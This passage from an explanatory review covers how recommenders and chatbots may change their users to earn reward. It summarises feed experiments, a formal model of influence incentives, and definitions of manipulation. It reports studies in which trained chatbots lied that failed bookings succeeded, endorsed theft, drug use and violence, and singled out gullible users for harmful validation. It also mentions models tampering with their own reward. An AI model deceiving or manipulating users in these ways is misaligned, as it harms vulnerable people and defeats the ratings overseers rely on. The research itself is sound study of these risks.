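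They also argue that the effect has a basis in research on social media, citing work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues. In a 2018 experiment, Bail's team paid American partisans to follow accounts from the opposing side. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarization, Republicans became more polarized, while the change among Democrats was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The simulation applies the effect equally to both sides and uses a finding about political attitudes to model clicks. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) notes that large field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarization.

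Kasirzadeh and Evans urged caution in using reinforcement learning for news and social media until someone found a workable safeguard. Micah Carroll and colleagues were developing one possible safeguard, penalties for systems that shift their users' preferences.

### Experiments on Facebook and X

Since 2023, several large experiments have tested whether real feeds change people's political views. Most measure *affective polarization*, or hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers commonly ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100.

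Two of the largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the researchers replaced people's algorithmically ranked feeds with feeds in reverse chronological order. The study had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. People with the chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, including more political ones, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes.

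The other experiment left the algorithm on but reduced the number of posts from friends, pages and groups who shared the user's politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, followed 23,377 Facebook users for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 54% of what the control group saw and 36% of what the treated group saw. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

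These results count against the idea that a feed constantly holds its users' opinions in place, so that they would revert if the feed changed. They are weaker evidence about whether the feed changed those opinions in the first place, because most participants had used Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of that earlier use. They also note that adding like-minded content, which they avoided for ethical reasons, might increase polarization more than removing it reduces polarization.

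*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and the reverse. This was possible because X let users choose between the two in 2023, and about a quarter of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for seven weeks.

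Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's politics, as in the Meta studies. But people who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change.

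The difference may be due to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts would then keep appearing even in a chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that the researchers could not measure.

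This is the clearest field evidence that a commercial feed can have a lasting effect on its users. The algorithm changed whom they followed, and so what they went on seeing. It may have promoted conservative activists because their posts were popular, rather than because promoting them would change people. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues add that such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

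### Changing particular kinds of content

Piccardi and colleagues altered X's feed without the platform's help. Their browser extension rearranged the feed as it loaded, using a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who had seen more felt about 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but this had faded by the final survey.

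In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to test five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people for up to six months. One promoted political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 SD, or 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. The effect is small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds when they used their phones.

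In both of these experiments the researchers decided what to promote. Bluesky lets outsiders build a complete feed, and a team led by William Brady used this to test ranking for engagement itself. As Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports, the team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based one contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

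The effect of a single post can be easier to detect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a survey in which people said how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left them with a worse view of their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. The study does not show whether such reactions last.

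### Video recommendations

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers towards ever more extreme videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, using videos about either gun control or the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, participants started with one video and then chose up to four more from recommendations. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the other, while a slanted system offered three on the same side and one on the other. The slanted system changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. In one study of the minimum wage, it moved conservatives by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it moved moderates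 who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Nearly all the other effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" more directly, by giving some people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. This also did not substantially change their attitudes. In the recommendations that Liu and colleagues had collected from YouTube itself, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, however, so an earlier version may have behaved differently. The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of use.

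### Did changing people bring in more reward?

Changing a user counts as user tampering only if it raises the system's later reward, which for a feed is usually engagement. The table shows each experiment's effects on both opinions and engagement.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on opinions | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* | Algorithm off | None detected | Large fall in time and activity |
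| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts | None detected | No significant change in time spent |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 0.12 SD more conservative | 0.14 SD higher |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | None detected | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder or 2.1 warmer | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Posts chosen to reduce division | 0.03 SD less polarized | Slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X |
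| Northwestern University | Ranking by engagement | Others seemed more hostile | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Liu and colleagues | More slanted recommendations | Little or none | No consistent change in viewing time |

Changes in engagement and changes in opinion do not reliably go together. Both clearly occurred when people turned on X's algorithm, but one did not necessarily cause the other. A feed full of popular posts would hold people's attention from the first day, before their opinions had time to change.

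There is better evidence that some harmful content increases engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms, and their own posts became less toxic. But the toxic posts may have increased engagement by arousing curiosity, which they did in a separate survey experiment, rather than by changing the people who read them.

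The results of two experiments look more like Kasirzadeh and Evans' polarization rule. The Facebook users who saw fewer like-minded posts and more from the other side became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they did see. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, some of whom received random posts instead of ranked ones. The group with random posts saw 27% fewer toxic posts, mainly because people with a taste for them used the platform less. But those people engaged more with the toxic posts they did find.

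In the simulation, a higher chance of clicking means that the user has become more partisan. This was apparently not the case on Facebook, where attitudes stayed the same. People may respond more to something they like when there is less of it. Total engagement with like-minded posts fell, so Facebook did not benefit. A system that tracks only clicks could not distinguish the effect of scarcity from a change in what people want.

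### Why a direct test is still missing

None of these experiments tested a system that had learned to change its users to get more reward. When researchers wrote the ranking rules, they decided in advance what to promote, and the rules did not adapt to get more reward from users later. The commercial feeds do learn, but according to Stray and colleagues they rank posts largely by predicted engagement. Those predictions need not include clicks that a post will cause next month by changing the reader. No experiment compared a feed whose training counted those later clicks with an otherwise identical feed whose training did not.

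The experiments could also have missed the relevant changes. An app that gave its readers a taste for crime stories, or a habit of checking the news every hour, could get many more clicks without affecting how they felt about Republicans or Democrats. Altering the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged, so the experiments could have missed indirect effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may affect attitudes indirectly by encouraging people to write the kinds of posts it promotes.

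A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same recommender, one trained on immediate clicks and the other on clicks over several months. Researchers would survey both groups' interests and opinions before and after. They would then move everyone to the same neutral feed and see whether people who had used the several-month version had become easier to get clicks from. Only a platform could easily run this at scale, and it would have to expose some people to a system that might be manipulating them. Kasirzadeh and Evans raised this ethical problem and suggested more realistic simulations as the next step.

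## What is being tampered with, and when changing a user pays

Researchers disagree about what to call this problem because they disagree about whether the user is part of the process that produces the reward or part of the world the system acts in. The answer affects which remedies could work, but it has less bearing on whether changing a user earns more reward than leaving them alone. That depends mainly on how people respond and how far ahead the system looks.

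### Is the user part of the reward process?

Everitt and colleagues say a feed meant to serve useful content tampers with its reward if it influences people's emotions to get more likes. A "like" is supposed to indicate that a post was useful, and this influence makes it a less reliable sign of usefulness.

Kasirzadeh and Evans prefer their own term, transition tampering, because the rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers stays the same however much the user changes. They regard the user as part of the environment. They add that the standard model of reward-function tampering assumes a correct setting that the agent cannot affect. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the designers want diamonds whatever the agent does. A user's interests play a similar role in a recommender, but the recommendations can change those interests.

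This reply is convincing when the reward is clicks, but less so for a chatbot whose developers keep retraining its reward model on users' ratings. If the chatbot makes its users fonder of flattery, the next reward model trained on their ratings will score flattery higher. The chatbot has then changed its reward function as well as its users, which fits Everitt and colleagues' category of feedback tampering.

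Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, use a different term, feedback gaming, for what their chatbots learned to do to simulated users. They call a user *gameable* if a system can use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. The customer who believes a false report that her table is booked is gameable in this sense, although her preferences do not change. It is useful to reserve "tampering" for deeper, lasting changes.

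The choice of term matters for remedies. Several of Everitt and colleagues' designs assume that the user's true preferences don't help predict what will happen next in the environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that this can't hold for a recommender, because its record of the environment consists largely of clicks, which depend on those preferences. If the designers removed the clicks from the record, the system could no longer learn what people like.

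It also affects what evidence is needed, because one conversation can show that a chatbot lied to win a thumbs-up, but not that it changed someone permanently.

### A model in which the person's judgement can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical model that does not depend on settling this dispute. Russell is one of the co-authors. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, which has a single fixed reward function. Their version, the *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), gives the person more than one reward function:

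$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,\mathcal{T},\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

S is the set of states of the outside world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change how the person will judge the next action.

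In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The table shows how each version of Bob scores each action.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

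These scores also cover what Bob in each state wants the system to do if he ends up in the other. In his natural state, he would want it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe in them, while as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy π can expect over a horizon of H steps if the person's judgement in cognitive state θ counts at every step. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy π satisfies

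$$V_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\theta(\pi')\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

In words, no single policy is best according to every version of the person the system could produce. One version of Bob thinks it best to show nothing, and the other thinks it best to show conspiracy theories every time. If all versions of a person agreed on a best policy, the designers could choose it.

When they disagree, the designers have to decide whose judgement counts at each step. A recommender that learns from clicks counts the judgement of whoever the user is at the time of the click. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*:

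$$U_{\text{RT}}=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\cdots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

Under real-time reward, θ and therefore the reward function can change from one step to the next, whereas $V_\theta$ uses the same θ to evaluate every step. Real-time reward is one of eight objectives the paper compares.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

People change without any help from a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy that always does nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that their cognitive state might take:

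$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An *influence incentive* exists if every policy that maximizes the objective influences the person in this sense. If even one of these policies does not alter the person's development, there is no incentive under this definition, because a system could earn the maximum reward without influencing the person.

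This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' idea of an instrumental goal, because the influence doesn't have to raise the reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people, there is an influence incentive, even though the agent gains nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects on people can be harmful.

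The definition applies whether the influence is good or bad, and in practice it may be unclear what counts as inaction. For a social-media feed, inaction could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing random posts, or shutting down the platform. Gauthier and colleagues used a chronological feed on X as their comparison, but a comparison with people who had left X might have given a different result. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and argue that designers who cannot define inaction should be especially cautious about influence.

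### How many steps it takes to pay

Bob starts in his natural state, so a system that shows him conspiracy theories gets a reward of −100 at the first step. Bob then becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives the system 100 at each later step. Over H steps the system earns a total of 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for doing nothing.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
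| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

With a horizon of two steps, the system recovers its initial loss but would still earn more by leaving Bob alone. With three or more steps, it earns the most real-time reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way.

One might object that Bob may be better off as a conspiracy theorist if he really gains 100 at each later step and loses only 100 at the first. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can compare and add the scores of two different versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute. Bob in his natural state also can't protect himself by giving the conspiracy theories a much lower score, because the other Bob could respond by raising his, and neither would have a reason to stop.

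Another of their examples makes the problem with adding scores clearer. This time, both versions of the person prefer the system to do nothing:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original person | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced person | 25 | 20 |

Influencing the person puts them in the second row, whichever row they were in before, and doing nothing puts them in the first. Over two steps, a system that does nothing earns 10, while one that influences the person and then does nothing earns 0 and then 25. Real-time reward therefore favours influence at every step but the last, because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything, even though neither version of the person wants the influence. A chatbot could likewise gain by making its users more generous raters, even if they never came to prefer its answers to anyone else's.

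### A small lasting gain is enough

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 applies when the person has only two possible cognitive states, an original one, $\theta_0$, and a changed one, $\theta'$. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the outcome of each action must be deterministic. The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.

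Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an endless run from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s′ be the state just after the influence, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never influence the person. The theorem requires a policy π and a positive number ε for which

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta')-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

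If a policy can change a person so that they yield even slightly more reward per step in the long run than the original person could, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. This means a system that plans that far ahead gets the most reward by changing the person.

Changing a user can increase total reward over a long horizon because the system loses reward once and gains some at every later step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news app loses five clicks while it gives a reader a new habit, and that the habit then brings in an extra 0.01 clicks per visit. The app recovers its loss after 500 visits and gains from then on. The proof uses a finite world without chance, where a fixed policy eventually repeats the same cycle and so has a definite long-run average reward that the first few steps don't affect. Because the number of policies to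 compare is finite, some horizon is long enough for influence to earn more than every policy that leaves the person alone.

The conditions are strict, and Bob does not meet them, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. If a habit fades, the system might have to renew it repeatedly, giving up reward each time. The theorem also applies only to undiscounted sums of reward. In the news-app example, a discount factor of 0.99 per visit makes all the future gains worth just under one click, so the app would never recover the five clicks it had lost. At 0.999, the gains are worth almost ten clicks, so influencing the user again increases the app's total discounted reward.

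The theorem is still worrying because it shows that a system can have an incentive to change users even when the effect on them isn't dramatic. But it does not show that training would find the policy. A gain of 0.01 clicks per visit that begins after a loss of five clicks would be very hard to detect in noisy data from real users.

### What a longer horizon changes

Theorem 1 seems to support using short horizons, and Krueger and colleagues treated short-sighted training as the simplest protection. But other researchers found cases where a system with a horizon of one still influences people, or where a longer horizon removes an incentive. Carroll and colleagues explain these results by separating three effects of the horizon.

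A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 recommendations to make someone dependent on an app, a system trained on episodes of 10 recommendations cannot do it during training. Influence that takes only one step is possible at any horizon.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing the user. The system can convert Bob in a single step, but this earns more reward than leaving him alone only if the horizon is at least three steps.

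The remaining effect works in the other direction, because a system with a longer horizon can account for harm that eventually lowers its reward. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users trust the system's recommendations less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trusting reader clicks on 50% of ordinary headlines and 70% of misleading ones, but that after a misleading headline she clicks on only 20% of what she sees the next day. With a horizon of one, the system chooses clickbait because 70% is more than 50%, and so it reduces her trust without planning for the future.

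With a horizon of two days, the best plan is an ordinary headline followed by clickbait, which earns 1.2. Two ordinary headlines earn 1.0, and starting with clickbait earns at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Under any fixed horizon, the best plan ends with clickbait because no later loss counts against it. A system that looks two days ahead and makes a new plan every day avoids this problem because it replaces each plan before reaching the plan's last day.

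According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. But no horizon protects against every kind of influence. They warn that longer horizons might also make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addiction, which a system with a short horizon could not have done.

Some influence earns more reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence earns less in total at horizons of up to five steps (4 against 5 at five), more from six steps (10 against 6) to fifteen (19 against 15), and less at every horizon from sixteen steps (15 against 16) onward. A designer could remove this incentive by making the horizon either shorter or longer.

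It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that predicts how long a user will keep watching in the current session after each possible video, then shows the video with the highest prediction. It chooses one video at a time without planning ahead, but the company retrains it on sessions that earlier versions helped to shape. Each retraining estimates the long-term value of a video under the current policy, and the new version picks the videos with the highest values. This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the estimates are accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the policy that a system planning for the whole session would have chosen.

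The effective horizon is therefore the period that the predicted measure covers. A recommender that predicts whether someone will still be a subscriber next year has a horizon of a year, even if its engineers describe it as short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues add that real platforms change constantly and make prediction errors, and that researchers have not established how much this weakens the effect.

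### Manipulation and legitimate influence

Carroll and colleagues also tell a more cheerful story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but exercise gives her energy, and she then scores nudges at 100. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of the nudge, or at least hesitate. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, a rule based only on the numbers must treat them the same way.

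Any test for manipulation therefore needs information that is not in the reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and identifies four recurring elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Teachers and therapists are a useful test case for each element, because their job is to change people and most of us do not consider them manipulators.

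A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. This incentive alone does not distinguish manipulation from teaching. Software that orders maths exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless without one. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive to change users, as when a language model picks up manipulative ways of speaking by imitating text from the internet.

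*Intent* is meant to exclude accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind. One possible test is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering relies on a similar comparison. But a good teacher also meets this criterion, because she plans how to change her students' minds and adapts when an explanation fails.

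*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a chatbot based on the aims of its designers or product, or on its foreseeable effects. A company could then be legally responsible for a feed that makes people anxious, even if nobody could find a plan inside the software.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion if the person is aware of it and agrees to it, coercion if the person is aware of it but does not agree, and manipulation if the person is unaware of it. As expected, this test does not count maths lessons as manipulation, because the student knows they are supposed to change what he believes. The test is less clear for a therapist's client, who may not recognize every technique the therapist uses.

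The definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) handles the therapist case better. It requires that an AI system covertly steer someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. A client who wants to overcome his panic attacks knows the goal of the therapy, even if he could not explain how it works. A reader whose news app is making her anxious may know that it personalizes her feed, but she probably doesn't know that her anxiety gets it more clicks.

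Manipulation is not always hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) argues that guilt trips can manipulate people who know what is going on. For example, a companion chatbot hides very little when it tells a user how lonely it will be if she logs off. Hidden influence is also difficult to measure, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

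Most people care about manipulation because it can cause *harm*, but judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If any departure from someone's original views counted as harm, all teaching would be harmful. It is better to compare people with how they would have developed without the system, but people can become more extreme or more unhappy on their own, and a good therapist tries to prevent that. Some have proposed leaving harm out and counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject this because nearly every AI system that deals with people influences them, and some people ask to be influenced.

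They suggest asking users in advance what they want from a system, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier answer matters because the influence may have caused the later approval. Bob and Diana both approve afterwards, Bob once he is a conspiracy theorist and Diana once she has exercised. But if Diana signed up for the trainer last week and asked it to ignore her excuses, she agreed to the nudges before they could affect her judgement.

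Prior agreement does not settle everything, because people's aims can change for good reasons and a service can drift from the purpose they agreed to. A client may see the same therapist every week for ten years because the sessions keep a lasting illness under control, or because the therapist has encouraged him to feel that he cannot cope alone. He might give the same glowing review in either case, and the therapist would collect the same fees.

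## Chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users, 2024 onward

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues reported that chatbots trained on their users' approval learned harmful ways to win it in all four settings tested: therapy, booking tickets, giving advice and discussing politics. The chatbots started from a model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The users were language models too, so the experiments are evidence about the behavior this training produces, but not about whether real people would change.

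### How the training worked

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Training went in rounds, to imitate a company that releases a chatbot, collects users' reactions and then retrains it. In each round, the chatbot talked to a new batch of simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Because a language model gives a probability to every possible rating, the reward could be an average weighted by those probabilities:

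$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10}k\,p(k)$$

For example, if the model playing the user gave a 60% chance to a rating of 8 and a 40% chance to a rating of 5, the reward would be 6.8.

The highest-rated one-sixteenth of the conversations then counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as thumbs-down, which makes ten of each out of 160. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on these examples with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, which is what a thumbs-up button supplies, and doesn't require comparisons between answers. It makes the chatbot more likely to write the good answers and less likely to write the bad ones. The updated chatbot then started the next round, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

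Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations for these conversations. No situation appeared twice in the same training run, so the chatbot couldn't succeed by memorizing replies.

### Four settings

The therapy setting covered twelve kinds of problem, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence. Each user had notes on their history and character, like the memory some commercial chatbots keep, and an opening message about the problem. In the first experiments, every user approved of replies that endorsed the harmful choice. In the instructions for playing an overspender, for instance, the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. After training, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and domestic violence. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The chatbot praised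 her plan, told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings," and advised her on how to avoid notice.

In the booking setting, users wanted a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking system always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. The instructions for simulating the user described someone who disliked errors. The chatbot learned to announce that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or to carry on as if there had been no error. It was instructed not to give out ticket details after an error, but it was also told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which may have made lying easier to learn.

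Users in the advice setting were undecided about a risky step, such as trying online gambling or skipping medication. After the chatbot's first reply, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation used that estimate to determine whether they did. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. When a transplant patient was unsure about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, it replied that missing one would make little difference.

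The political questions came from simulated liberals, conservatives, socialists and alt-right supporters, whose wording hinted at their views. The chatbot already tended to agree with people, and after this training it agreed with even the most extreme users. It praised Stalin when one user asked whether real change sometimes required violence.

The table shows the average rating that users gave before and after training, when every user in the therapy setting was gameable.

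| Setting | Replies per conversation | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 2 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | 2 | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | 1 | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Because higher ratings could have come from better service, Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the conversations for harm and deception. In the advice setting, they counted how often users took the harmful step. By these measures, harm rose steeply in every setting.

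Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This was not obvious in advance, even with users who rewarded bad behaviour, because the training method only samples replies that the chatbot might already give, and the original model almost never endorsed a relapse or invented a booking. Presumably some replies were slightly more approving than others and scored slightly better, and each round of training widened the difference.

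Some of what a chatbot learned in one setting carried over to others. A chatbot trained only on therapy conversations got an average score of 9.56 from the political users, almost as high as the one trained on political conversations. Training on advice raised the booking score from 2.91 to 7.68, because the chatbot had begun to lie about bookings. But training on politics raised the therapy score only from 4.30 to 4.54, and training on bookings had little effect in the other settings.

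Earlier in 2024, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues had studied a more dramatic kind of spread in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained models on a series of tasks that began with sycophancy, then tested whether the models would tamper directly with their own reward. The models did, but very rarely, and it took a carefully designed sequence of tasks. Ordinary approval was enough to make Williams and Carroll's chatbots harmful, though they never tampered with how their reward was calculated.

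### Singling out two users in a hundred

Many real people would give a poor rating to a therapist who endorsed a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable users, who rewarded validation, and users who rewarded honest and supportive advice. In the most demanding version, only 2% of users were gameable.

To see why training might still produce harmful replies, suppose users give +1 to a reply they like and −1 to one they dislike. These scores are invented, but their exact values don't affect the reasoning.

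| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96 |
| Validates everyone | 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96 |
| Validates only the gameable 2% | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00 |

A chatbot that validated everyone would score very poorly. The highest-scoring policy is to be honest with 98 people in a hundred and tell the other two what they want to hear. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would see it rise from 0.96 to 1.00 and might mistake this for a small improvement in service.

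The chatbot learned this selective policy. It behaved well with ordinary users, whose average rating rose slightly, from 6.79 to 7.14, and harmfully with gameable users, whose average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50. When all the users in training were gameable, the final average rating was 1.42 from ordinary users and 8.61 from gameable ones. This suggests that training with 2% gameable users pleased them somewhat less than training with only gameable users. However, the share of gameable users in training made almost no difference to the measured harm in how the chatbot treated them.

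One comparison used two versions of Mateo, a simulated restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both versions had the same history and sent the same message, asking for help before he lost everything, but the notes about him differed. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they said he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that his anger was a strength and that he should yell at his staff and family more often.

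Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data, and it can learn about a rare kind of user if it sees enough examples. If 2% of users are gameable, a service with a million users has 20,000 of them.

Paid annotators offer some protection against manipulation because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a chatbot that remembers its users can learn what works on each kind of person.

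### Without the word "gullible"

Targeting gameable users increases reward only if the chatbot can identify them. Let q be the probability that a particular user is gameable, given the chatbot's input. With the invented scores above, validating this user yields an average reward of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and honesty yields 1 − 2q, so validation is better only when q is above one half. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise q above one half.

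In the main experiment, Williams and colleagues told Claude to portray each gameable user in the notes as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and every other user as independent. Reviewers of the paper objected that this gave away which users were gameable, and the team ran four more experiments with different clues.

In one experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. It did so faster than it had learned to target people with gullible traits, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful. In another experiment, there were no notes, but the chatbot again learned quickly when users' opening messages differed in fairly obvious ways. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to distinguish users by a single message but did better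 after seeing a second.

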